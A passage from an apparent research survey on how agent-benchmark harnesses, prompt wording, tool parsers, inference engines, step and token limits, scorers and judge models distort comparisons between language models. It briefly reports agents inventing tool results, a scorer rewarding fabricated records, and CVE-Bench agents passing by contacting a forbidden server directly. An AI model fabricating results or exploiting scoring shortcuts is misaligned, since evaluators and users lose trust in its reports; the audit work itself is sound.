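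Models with adjustable reasoning effort allow a better experiment, since only the setting changes and the parameters stay the same, but the workflow's fixed limits can still distort the result. When García-Carrasco and colleagues first ran Qwen 3.8 at its default effort, it produced about 65,000 characters of reasoning, reached the response length limit and returned nothing. After they lowered the effort to medium, it scored 93.3%. A comparison of the two settings under that limit would have suggested that more reasoning makes the agent fail, but a higher limit might have reversed the result.

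## Experiments that keep the model and change the workflow

A response limit in the workflow can determine a model's score by making the model return nothing at one reasoning setting. Researchers can measure such effects by keeping the model and changing one part of the workflow. In the earlier notation, they estimate B(M,H2) − B(M,H1), the change in one model's score when harness H2 replaces harness H1.

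Running one model under two workflows measures how much the workflow changes the results. A comparison between two models would contain this difference as error if the workflow changed along with the model. Repeating the experiment with several models shows whether the workflow change affects some models more than others. If it does, the result of even a controlled comparison depends on which workflow the researchers fixed.

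### Wording and information

The wording of a request can affect whether an agent calls a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this with six open models in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. One of their sets has 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, and the models could call a chemistry program that returns the answer. The researchers asked every question in five wordings, none of which mentioned the tools.

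In one test, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for the number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) in a molecule, using five wordings of the question. With four of them, the model called the tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, used up its tokens without calling the tool and answered incorrectly. When the researchers included the tool's output in the prompt, the model answered correctly with all five wordings.

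The researchers split a model's accuracy under a given wording into

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀),

where c is the share of runs with at least one tool call, a₁ is the accuracy of those runs and a₀ is the accuracy of the others. On the molecule questions, a₁ was between 97% and 100% for every model, so accuracy mostly followed c. For Qwen3-8B, c varied by 43 points between wordings. The model answered 52% of the questions correctly when it reasoned without tools. If that is roughly its a₀, a wording that lowers c by 43 points costs it about 0.43 × 46 = 20 points.

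Qwen3-30B-A3B got almost every molecule question right with the tool, whatever the wording, so the measured gap between the two models depends on how the question is worded. In a series of Qwen3 models, the 4-billion and 8-billion ones called tools more or less often depending on the wording, while those from 14 billion up called them under almost every wording. Comparing a model from each group could therefore show a large size effect under one prompt and a small one under another. But larger models are not always more consistent, since the older Qwen2.5-72B varied more than any of the Qwen3 models.

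To measure how wording affects comparisons, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the difference D(w) between two models under each wording w and calculated its spread, max D(w) − min D(w). On the molecule questions, the median spread was 17 points when the models had to call the tool and 2 points when the prompt already contained its output. They compared each of the 15 pairs of models under four ways of writing a molecule, for 60 comparisons in total. Relative to reasoning without tools, using tools widened the spread in 37 of them and narrowed it in 2. Four of the 15 pairs changed order between wordings by a clear margin when the models used tools, and none did without them.

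Part of the cause was an instruction to give only the answer, which researchers often add to make scoring easier. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs under the wording with that instruction and in at least 61% under the others. But the wordings that led to fewer calls varied widely across the six models, so dropping one bad wording would not solve the problem. A different description of the tools made three models call them in nearly every run, and so did the native calling interface in the three models tested with it. Both changes removed the extra spread on the molecule questions, but a third description did not.

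These results are strongest for tools that answer the question outright, as the cost tool roughly did in the edge study. On questions about tables and mathematics, where the tools only return intermediate values, call frequency explained less than a tenth of the variation in model differences. One wording may be enough to pick a good model, but not to measure how much better it is. Choosing the best model under one wording and using it under the others lost 3 points on average on questions about music notation, and less than 1 point elsewhere.

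Prompts also differ in how much they tell the agent, and this can matter more than wording. In the 432 configurations that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, an agent has to find and run a published scientific model, for example one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. The prompt contains nothing beyond the task, or names the right model, or also explains how to load it, or gives a complete recipe. The researchers scored each run by

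G = (S − B) / (R − B),

where S is the agent's score, B is the language model's score without any agent, and R is the score of the scientific model when the researchers ran it themselves. An agent that matches R gets 1.

For each factor, they then divided the range of average G across its levels by the standard deviation between repeated runs. Information had an effect of 1.5 to 1.9 on the three tasks where G applies. Model size had an effect of 0.2 to 1.3, although the largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. These effects depend on the levels chosen, and going from no help to a full recipe is a big step. Even so, two teams could easily produce a false model effect if only one of them named the right scientific model in its prompt. With Claude Sonnet 5, information mattered less than the time limit, so the ranking of factors does not hold for every model.

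### Agent strategy

A harness may also have several strategies for getting from one step to the next. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, has four, and a single flag selects between them. The tool-calling strategy uses the model's structured channel, "act" has the model write its action as text, "react" asks for written reasoning before each action, and "few-shot" adds example conversations. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models under each strategy on the same 15 retail tasks, changing only the flag.

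| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| React | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 0.267, or 4 of the 15 tasks, when react replaced tool-calling. It tied with Sonnet under act and came last under react. But when the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling runs unchanged, Sonnet's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it completed two tasks it had previously failed. That 0.133 increase is half the largest strategy effect. None of the three models' scores differed significantly between best and worst strategy, and the researchers present the figures only as estimates.

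The most convincing pattern is that react came last for all three models. Across the models, the best and worst strategies gave different results in 20 cases, and the best strategy did better in 15 of them. That would be unlikely by chance if the 20 cases were independent, but they come from the same 15 tasks, and the best and worst strategies were picked after seeing the results. A few repeated runs on more tasks would settle whether the difference is real.

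The flag changes error handling as well as the style of reasoning. The tool-calling strategy ends a run when the model writes malformed JSON, while react tolerates the error. That difference alone should have given react an advantage, so something else in react must have hurt these models more.

### Tool definitions and parsers

The harness has to describe a tool before a model can call it, and Zhu and colleagues list several incompatible rules that providers set for these descriptions. OpenAI allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a tool's name, up to 64 characters. Gemini rejects descriptions with the keyword "additionalProperties", which specifies whether a call may include arguments that the description doesn't list. vLLM, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, accepts descriptions as written. A tool named "billing.daily_cost" would work on vLLM but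 fail at OpenAI because of the dot. Researchers can keep the descriptions identical by using only what every provider accepts, or they can write a version for each provider and argue that the versions are equivalent.

The model receives these definitions as text, not as structured data. Tang and Zheng (2026) explain in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* that the serving software writes them into the prompt using the model's chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into one text with markers for each speaker. The software then has to convert the model's output back into a structured call. Native calling uses the format that the model saw in training, while parsing calls from ordinary text allows one format for every model.

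The choice of format can change the result completely. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tools, tests both formats with a small set of tools and with a much larger one.

| Tools available | Model | Native calls | Calls written as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set | Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 35.6 |
| Small set | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Large set | Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
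| Large set | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.9 | 20.7 |

With the small set, Claude's lead shrinks from 35 points to 7 when both models write their calls as text. With the large set, Claude goes from leading by 43 points to trailing by 6. *MCPVerse* attributes this to a mismatch between its text format and the one Claude learned in training, because Claude often invented the tools' results instead of waiting for them. Both models had identical instructions, so a controlled comparison in this format would have been correct, but it would have badly misled anyone who uses Claude through its normal interface.

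Native calling works better for some models and tasks, and writing calls as text works better for others. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that two small Llama models did better on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard when they wrote calls as text. GPT-5 nano did better with text on simple tasks and with native calls on longer ones. The paper reports results from the better method for each model, so the interface varies along with the model.

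A parser can drop a model's tool call even when the call is sensible. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case with Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's label for each call should contain the word "functions", the tool's name and a number, as in "functions.search:2", but in some runs the model wrote only "search:2".

| | Strict parser | More forgiving parser |
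|---|---|---|
| Model's label | search:2 | search:2 |
| Rule for finding the tool | Read the text between the dot and the colon | Read the text before the colon, ignoring "functions." if present |
| Result | There is no dot, so the program raises an error and discards the call | The tool is "search", and the call runs |

vLLM used the strict rule at the time, and the other rule is a simple alternative. The model made the mistake because earlier calls in the conversation came from another system and had labels such as "search:0", which it imitated. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming old labels before passing them to the model.

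Such failures are easy to mistake for a lack of ability. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a run ends at the first reply without a recognised tool call. Most of one model's failures under this rule occurred because the installed version of Ollama, which served the model, couldn't parse its calls. The researchers still counted these runs as model failures because they had fixed the rule in advance to avoid adjusting it to the results. They reported the reasons separately so that readers can see what the rule measured.

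### Context handling

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of one coding harness, Yuj. It gives stronger evidence than the τ-bench slice because it has more tasks and compares the results task by task. In the control, the model sees the whole conversation at every step, and the run stops when the conversation no longer fits in the context window, even if the repair is unfinished.

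The other configuration keeps the full record but shows the model a shorter version. Once the prompt fills half the window, the harness leaves the four newest tool results intact and cuts the middle out of the rest, with stricter limits the older a result is. If the model fails repeatedly or keeps reading without making an edit, the harness reminds it to try something else. A few other rules correct or block predictable problems with commands.

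With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a context window of 20,480 tokens, the control solved 43 of 169 software-repair tasks and the second configuration solved 72. The second configuration solved 34 tasks that the control did not, and the control solved 5 that the second did not. Lewis then repeated the comparison on the same tasks with larger context windows.

| Context window | Control | Shortened history and stall detection | Difference in points (95% interval) |
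|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (10.7 to 23.7) |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (0.6 to 13.0) |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) |

The advantage disappears when the window is large enough for the whole conversation. This suggests that most of the advantage came from saving space, although Lewis changed all the rules together and can't separate their effects. A small window can also hurt performance on its own. In the control column, the same model in the same harness solved more than twice as many tasks with the largest window as with the smallest, though Lewis ran the three comparisons at different times.

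Three other models also solved more tasks with the second configuration at the smallest window, but the gains varied. Devstral went from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral was 10 tasks in the first configuration and 1 in the second.

Each model attempted each task only once per configuration, so some of these differences are noise. Because tasks from the same software repository resemble each other, Lewis also averaged the results by repository. After this averaging and a correction for multiple comparisons, the increase in solved tasks was no longer significant, but the increase in the average share of failing tests that the agent repaired, from 28% to 49%, still was. The second configuration also used about twice as many model calls, largely because the control stopped when its context window filled. The experiment therefore measures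 what a user would gain by switching configurations, not which one makes better use of the same amount of computation.

### Limits on steps, tokens and time

A step limit favours models that do more in each step. Suppose two models could each diagnose 60 of 100 incidents with unlimited steps, but model A searches several logs with one command while model B opens them one at a time. A completes 57 of its 60 diagnoses within 12 steps and B completes 41, so these would be their scores under the edge study's 12-step limit. The 16-point gap would matter to an operator who has to impose that limit, but it would not show which model is better at diagnosis.

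*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that a 20-step limit affected models unevenly. Claude Opus 5 reached it in 0.5% of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2%. Doubling the limit raised Claude's pass rate by 1.8 points and Gemini's by 10 points, from 3% to 13%. But Gemini still reached the new limit in 44.1% of rounds, often after rereading files or repeating commands. A model can therefore run out of steps because it works in small steps or because it repeats work without making progress, and the share of runs that reach the limit doesn't show which. Raising the limit helps to distinguish the two, because a slow but productive model passes more tasks when it has more steps.

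Past a certain point, extra steps usually stop helping. In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual agent benchmark, raising the limit from 10 to 30 steps added 10.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but going from 30 to 50 added only 0.3 and 1.4. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research workflows, agents gained little beyond 10 tool calls. How many steps are enough depends on the tasks. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents work on three-dimensional scenes, scores rose by 12 to 28 points between 10 and 150 steps, and the ranking of the configurations changed. A pilot run at two limits would show whether scores in a planned comparison still depend strongly on the step limit.

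A token limit works the same way within a single reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. With a limit of 8 tokens, the model got 0.08% right, because every answer stopped before reaching a result. It got 51.55% right with 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. In a separate run with thinking mode on and a total limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them for reasoning and scored 8.4%.

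Time limits can have opposite effects on different models. Wiedmann and colleagues gave three Qwen3.5 models 5, 10 or 20 minutes. With more time, all three finished a larger share of their runs. Among finished runs, the average score rose for the largest model but fell for the two smaller ones. A likely explanation is that weaker models often use the extra time to continue an approach that isn't working and eventually submit a poor answer. Under a shorter limit, those runs would have ended without an answer and been excluded from the average. But this can't fully explain the pattern, which largely remained when the researchers compared only configurations that finished under every limit.

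Extra time also helped more when the prompt explained how to use the scientific model. Whether a run finishes is partly chance, since 42% of configurations finished in some of their five runs but not in others. A comparison that reports only the average score of finished runs can therefore show the effect of time in the wrong direction, so it should also report the completion rate.

### Serving the same model in different ways

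Researchers who use open models also choose the software that runs them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five inference engines and on a reference implementation, Hugging Face's Transformers. They kept the hardware, prompts and nominal precision constant, set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time. Their benchmark tasks required single answers and involved no tools. The results for two of the models on mathematics problems show how much an engine can change a comparison.

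| Engine | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 90.8% | 78.5% | 12.4 points |
| vLLM | 90.5% | 78.3% | 12.2 points |
| LMDeploy | 90.5% | 73.5% | 16.9 points |
| Ollama | 90.8% | 61.9% | 28.9 points |

Both models ran on the same engine in each row, yet the gap between them more than doubles from the reference to Ollama. Pape and colleagues traced most of the loss to two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start marker to prompts the researchers had already formatted. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse recent tokens and so interferes with a long chain of reasoning. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. The marker didn't affect Qwen3 4B because its template doesn't use one.

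Researchers can correct such defaults once they know about them. The remaining numerical differences are smaller but harder to remove. On a set of 198 science questions, changing how one engine reuses earlier computations or breaks ties between tokens moved a score by up to 3.5 points, in no consistent direction. The models ranked in the same order on most engines, and the one reversal was between two models with similar scores. But 3.5 points is larger than several of the size and generation effects in the previous section. Researchers can't detect the problem by repeating runs on one engine, because every run uses the same defaults.

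The effect on agents could be larger, since a changed token can lead to a different tool call. Verma found that changing only the routine that computes attention altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers. In *AGIBenchmark*, repeated runs on one machine agreed token for token, but runs on machines with different graphics drivers diverged even with the same seeds. Different text can still get the same score, and neither result shows how many agent tasks would change from success to failure.

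Chat templates have caused much larger failures. In the tests of Kimi K2 on vLLM, the model made only 218 successful tool calls in about 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 through Moonshot's own service. One cause was that vLLM silently dropped a setting that makes the template open the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying. Another was that vLLM turned empty messages into lists, and the template then printed the lists' code in the prompt. After Moonshot corrected the templates, successful calls rose to about 1,000.

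Some of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents these calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce. The official result therefore depends partly on software that doesn't come with the downloaded model, and neither figure measures the model alone.

Customers of hosting companies can't inspect most of this. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot reports widespread differences between its official service and other hosts of its models. It traced many users' complaints to wrong decoding settings, and its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. The programmer Simon Willison notes that even knowing how heavily a host has quantized a model may not be enough to predict how well the model performs.

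### Identical and equivalent conditions

A fixed tool workflow can therefore keep some conditions identical across models. Other conditions can only be equivalent, meaning that they differ in detail but the researchers have reason to think they suit each model equally well.

| Condition | What can be identical | What may be only equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | The text that the researchers supply | The chat template that surrounds it, which differs between model families |
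| Tool calls | One text format and one parser | Each model's native format |
| Step limit | The number of steps | The amount of work a model does in each step |
| Context window | The number of tokens | The amount of text that fits, because models divide text into tokens differently |
| Weights | The numerical precision | The file, if an engine needs its own converted version |
| Engine and hardware | One local installation for open models | The servers of different providers |
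| Decoding | Settings that every model accepts | Settings that a provider fixes or rejects |

Even when an experiment keeps the same model, the weights can differ unexpectedly. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026), four ways of running a model loaded numerically identical weights, but Ollama loaded a converted version from its own library. Both versions had 16-bit precision, so a short description of the experiment would have made them look the same. Decoding settings can also differ without the researchers choosing to change them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues requested a temperature of zero from every model, but the services for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting, so those two models ran at their providers' defaults.

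Comparisons of size within one generation are the easiest to control, because the models usually share a template, a call format and a tokenizer. Models of different generations or variants differ in these more often. Qwen's coder models, for example, use a special call format. Comparisons between an open model and a hosted one are the hardest to control, because the researchers control the software for only one of them.

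When conditions are assumed to be equivalent but aren't identical, researchers can test that assumption. Moonshot's verification tool sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to another host, then compares how often each produces a valid tool call. Pape and colleagues similarly recommend that leaderboards run a model on both a reference implementation and a faster engine and publish the difference in score.

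## Audits of workflows and scorers that hide model differences

Even when every model runs under the same conditions, a comparison can reveal little about the models if the harness does the difficult work or the scorer gives marks for something other than a correct result. In an audit published in September 2026, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who also ran the τ-bench strategies described above, found both problems in ComtradeBench, a benchmark they had published themselves.

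ComtradeBench imitates the job of collecting public trade statistics. The agent requests records page by page from a simulated online service, which sometimes returns an error, repeats a record or mixes totals with ordinary rows. The agent must fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records with a summary and a log. A random seed determines all the data and faults, so the researchers can regenerate the correct answer for any run.

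### A harness that does the work

In the published version, the harness handled nearly every step, from retrying failed requests to submitting the result. The model only filled in slots, such as which query to run. Agents built on Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

The script's score raises the suspicion that the harness, rather than the models, was responsible for the high scores, but it doesn't prove this. A programmer who knows the faults in advance can write a script that handles them, and it would score well under any harness. The models' averages also differed, with GPT-5 at 93.2 and Llama 3.3 70B at 89.3, both below the script, although the systems differed noticeably on only one of the ten tasks.

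The submitted files are better evidence. The researchers ran seven models in this harness on a task with duplicate records, using five seeds, and for each seed all seven models submitted identical files. Comparing model sizes on this task would show an effect of exactly zero, and more runs would only make that result look more certain. The Qwen coders that tied at 33.9% in the edge study may have tied for other reasons, but the saved traces would show whether they gave the same answers.

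When models produce identical files, an operator who plans to keep the harness can use the cheapest model, which will do the job as well as the most expensive one. But the files don't show which model handles errors better.

### A scorer that checks the paperwork

The scorer divided its 100 points among six criteria, none of which compared the submitted values with the true ones. The correctness criterion compared the number of submitted rows with the number the agent had declared. The robustness criterion gave marks for logging a retry, whether or not the retry recovered any records.

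Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer by submitting three prepared results for a task with 2,345 records. They also graded each one by F1, which compares the submission with the true records:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of submitted rows that are correct, counting duplicates and totals as errors. R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits two thirds of the true records and no incorrect rows scores 0.80.

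| Submission | Published scorer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Invented records in the right format | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| No records, but a tidy summary and log | 0.648 | 0.000 |

In another test, the scorer deducted 0.398 when the summary contradicted correct records. An agent could therefore lose far more for an inconsistent summary than for inventing all its data.

The choice of scorer changed the conclusion of one of the team's own experiments. The team had preregistered the hypothesis that agents do worse when difficulty rises during a run than when it stays constant at the same average. Under the published scorer, GPT-5 showed a small but statistically significant effect of 0.011. Under F1, the effect on the same runs was practically zero.

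### Changing the harness and the scorer

The researchers then tested both problems together in a 2×2 design. They compared the published harness with a bare one, in which the model makes every decision and writes the submission itself, and scored every run both ways. They reused the task with duplicate records and ran five seeds for each model and harness.

In the published harness, every model scored 0.987 with the published scorer and 1.000 on F1. The next table shows the scores in the bare harness.

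| Model | F1 | Published scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Changing only the scorer leaves all seven models tied, because F1 correctly grades records that the harness has already cleaned. Changing only the harness spreads the scores out, but the spread is misleading. Four models submitted perfect records but scored from 0.768 to 0.948, while Llama submitted no correct records and still scored 0.523, not far below GPT-4o. Changing both makes the scores follow the quality of the records, although this task is too easy to separate the top four models.

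A larger experiment used the bare harness and F1 on five tasks, with ten seeds each, and added an eighth model.

| Model | Average F1 | Lowest of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 |

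The top four models got full marks on three of the five tasks, so their order depends on the other two. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the lowest score, since an operator may care more about the worst run than the average. GPT-5 and Haiku differ by only 0.006 on average, but GPT-5 failed one run out of 50 completely. A single failure is weak evidence that Haiku is more reliable.

### Which decisions the model has to make

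Two propositions in the audit explain these results. The first is that if the harness makes every decision that matters and the scorer checks only the format and the agent's own report, no analysis of the scores can reveal anything about the models. The second is that if the model makes all those decisions and a better result always gets a higher score, any difference in score between two models on the same seeds comes from a difference in what they did.

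But what a model does in one run is partly chance, so the second proposition doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in 14 of 30 runs. In every run, it first requested page 0, although the pages start at 1, and the service returned an error message that wrongly suggested trying again. In the successful runs, GPT-4o eventually requested page 1 and submitted perfect records. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up and submitted nothing. It never had trouble removing duplicates, so its score on this task measured how it responded to a misleading error message.

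The propositions lead to a condition that researchers can check for any benchmark: the decisions it claims to measure must be among those the model makes. In symbols,

D_claimed ⊆ D_model.

The harness can take over other decisions without harm. For example, the edge study's one-call-per-turn rule prevents models from batching calls, but the study doesn't claim to measure batching. If a benchmark fails the condition, its developers can return the decisions to the model or present the score as that of the whole system. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the models also have to make different choices and those choices have to affect the result.

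### Too much harness and too little

Zhang and colleagues define three levels of harness control. At level 0, the harness does everything, as in the published benchmark. At level 1, the harness turns the pages and writes the file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip a page after an error. At level 2, the model does everything.

Level 1 didn't isolate judgement at first, although it looks like the best way to do so. None of the three models skipped a page in 120 runs, because retrying had no penalty. All three collected about 83% of the records, the most the simulated service allowed. After the researchers limited the number of requests, the models skipped pages 38 times in another 120 runs.

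Level 2 has the opposite problem, because its score mixes poor judgement with clerical failure. Llama collected about 83% of the records at level 1 but submitted an empty file at level 2. Llama and Qwen both scored zero at level 2 because they failed to write out the records in a valid submission, so their scores don't show how either model handles errors or duplicates.

On one task, the output limit was too low for any agent to submit all 750 records. Each record takes about 54 tokens, so the full submission needs around 40,000, but the limit was 6,000 tokens for some models and 12,000 for others. With 6,000 tokens, an agent can submit at most 111 records, which caps F1 at 0.26. The researchers left this task out of the averages. They suggest letting agents submit in several parts or send only the record identifiers, but have not tested either.

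The right level therefore depends on the question. If a company's agents will have to copy out long records, failing to do so is a real weakness and should count in the score. If the question is which model makes better decisions, the harness should do the copying.

### How common bad scorers are

ComtradeBench's scorer seems unusual. Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, mostly by reading their code, and found no other that graded mainly format. Six mainly checked the outcome. But checking outcomes doesn't guarantee a sound score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found flawed scoring in seven of ten popular benchmarks and flawed tasks in seven.

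τ-bench shows how this can happen. Its scorer compares the final state of a database with the correct one, and it does catch a wrong entry. Some customers ask for something impossible, though, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and then the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. Tasks like these can hide differences between models, because a model that gives up gets the same credit as one that looks up the rules and refuses.

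### Five judges and one order

Many agent tasks have no database or list of records to check, so researchers use a judge model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five judges grade the same conversations. The 500 scenarios came from procedures the team had extracted from real support calls. Every agent had the same instructions, simulated tools and simulated customer.

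Three of the agents used Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, so their scores give a size effect under each judge.

| Judge | 4B | 9B | 27B | Gain from 4B to 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0% | 14.6% | 16.8% | 8.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 10.6% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.2% | 27.4% | 34.2% | 13.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 20.0% | 26.6% | 16.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | 31.2% | 41.6% | 19.2 points |

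All five judges rank the three models in the same order, but the 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate ranges from 16.8% to 41.6% depending on the judge. The size effect more than doubles from the strictest judge to the most lenient. Using the same scorer for every model can therefore preserve their ranking, but the scores and the gaps between them still depend on which scorer is used. If a team had graded the 4-billion model with Gemma and the 27-billion model with GPT-5, the smaller model would have scored higher.

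Part of the spread comes from the pass rule. A conversation passes only if it ends appropriately, contains no invented actions, passes some automatic checks, and scores at least 4 out of 5 both for following the procedure and for respecting the company's restrictions. A slightly stricter judge can push many conversations below one of these thresholds. GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 2.35 for following the procedure, while Gemma gave an average of 3.03.

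The five matching rankings are also weaker evidence than they look, because all the judges scored the same conversations. If the 27-billion-parameter model had been lucky in those runs, every judge would have scored it higher. With GPT-5.5 as judge, it leads the 9-billion-parameter model by only 2.2 points, which is within the paired margin of roughly ±3.

The judges often disagreed about individual conversations. Laskar and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ,

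κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B agreed on 80.3% of verdicts. But both judges marked most conversations as failures, so they would have agreed on about 66% by chance, and their κ is only 0.41. The average κ over all pairs of judges was 0.52. Without human grades for comparison, nobody can tell which judge is most accurate.

Simple automatic checks could not replace the judges. A program that checked whether the agent had called the required tools, avoided unavailable ones and ended the conversation passed Ministral 8B in 86.8% of cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 79.8%. The judges passed Ministral in 10.8% of cases on average and Qwen in 21.6%, and every judge preferred Qwen.

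### When a judge changes the order

Judges' rankings are least reliable when two agents have similar success rates. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared judges' scores for 25 customer-service agents with a measure of task success based mainly on the final database. All four judges recovered the overall order well. But among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, the main judge preferred the less successful agent in 31% of cases, compared with under 1% for pairs that were far apart. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the measured success rates, since such small gaps are partly noise. Leaving pairs unranked when the judge's scores were too close reduced the error rate to 14.8%. Many of the size and generation effects described earlier are smaller than 10 points.

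Judges can also favour models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four judges graded seven complaint-handling agents. Compared with the other judges, each was most generous to agents from its own family. The judges mostly agreed on the overall order, but the DeepSeek judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash above Llama 3.3 70B and the other three ranked it below. In *AgentLens* (2026), two judges compared a pair of closely matched coding agents and picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other judge's family. On average, both judges still chose the same winner.

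In the customer-support study, only the GPT-5 judge ranked the GPT-5 agent above Qwen 3.5 27B. The 2.6-point lead could be due to chance or favouritism. Size comparisons within one family are safer, because a preference for the family should help every size about equally and mostly cancel out. The preference may not cancel between generations if a judge's style is closer to one release than another.

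A judge may also be poorly suited to the task. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine chat systems, not agents. The two best judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. The worst matched the voters on 21 pairs, when guessing would give 18, but it ran with reasoning switched off. A second judge is only a partial safeguard, because the two best judges, though from different companies, both misordered one pair on which the voters had a clear preference.

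A judge's ratings also depend on what the judge can see. In *GAUGE*, three people rated conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% that failed in the whole sample. A judge model that also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall.

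### Checks to run before a comparison

Researchers can find many of these problems before paying for a full set of runs. Zhang and colleagues audited ComtradeBench, τ-bench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in seconds of computing time, with no new model calls, because they used prepared submissions and saved results.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Replace the model with a simple script inside the same harness | The script scores about as well as the models |
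| Run an agent that does nothing | It passes some of the tasks |
| Compare the answers that different models submit in a pilot | They are identical on most tasks |
| Give the scorer correct, empty, invented and duplicated results | A worse result scores as high as the correct one |
| Run a known solution under the planned limits | It can't get full marks |
| Try fixed rules, such as always retrying or always skipping | The choice makes no difference to the score |
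| Have people grade a sample of runs without seeing the model's name | The scorer makes more mistakes with one model than with another |

The last check is most informative on runs where two scorers disagree. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, had a person review 120 runs, weighted towards those where a judge model and a set of checking programs disagreed. The person sided with the judge on 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and with the programs on 19 of the 24 that only the programs had passed. Both scorers had therefore mostly erred by failing good runs. The review also found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary requirement.

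Suspiciously high scores are also worth auditing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues noticed that agents kept passing one type of attack in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it directly themselves. When the researchers blocked this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%.

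## Experiments that cross models with harnesses

Two harnesses can both pass an audit and still give different size, generation or variant effects. Researchers have to run every model under every harness to find out whether the effects differ.

### Three similar models in three harnesses

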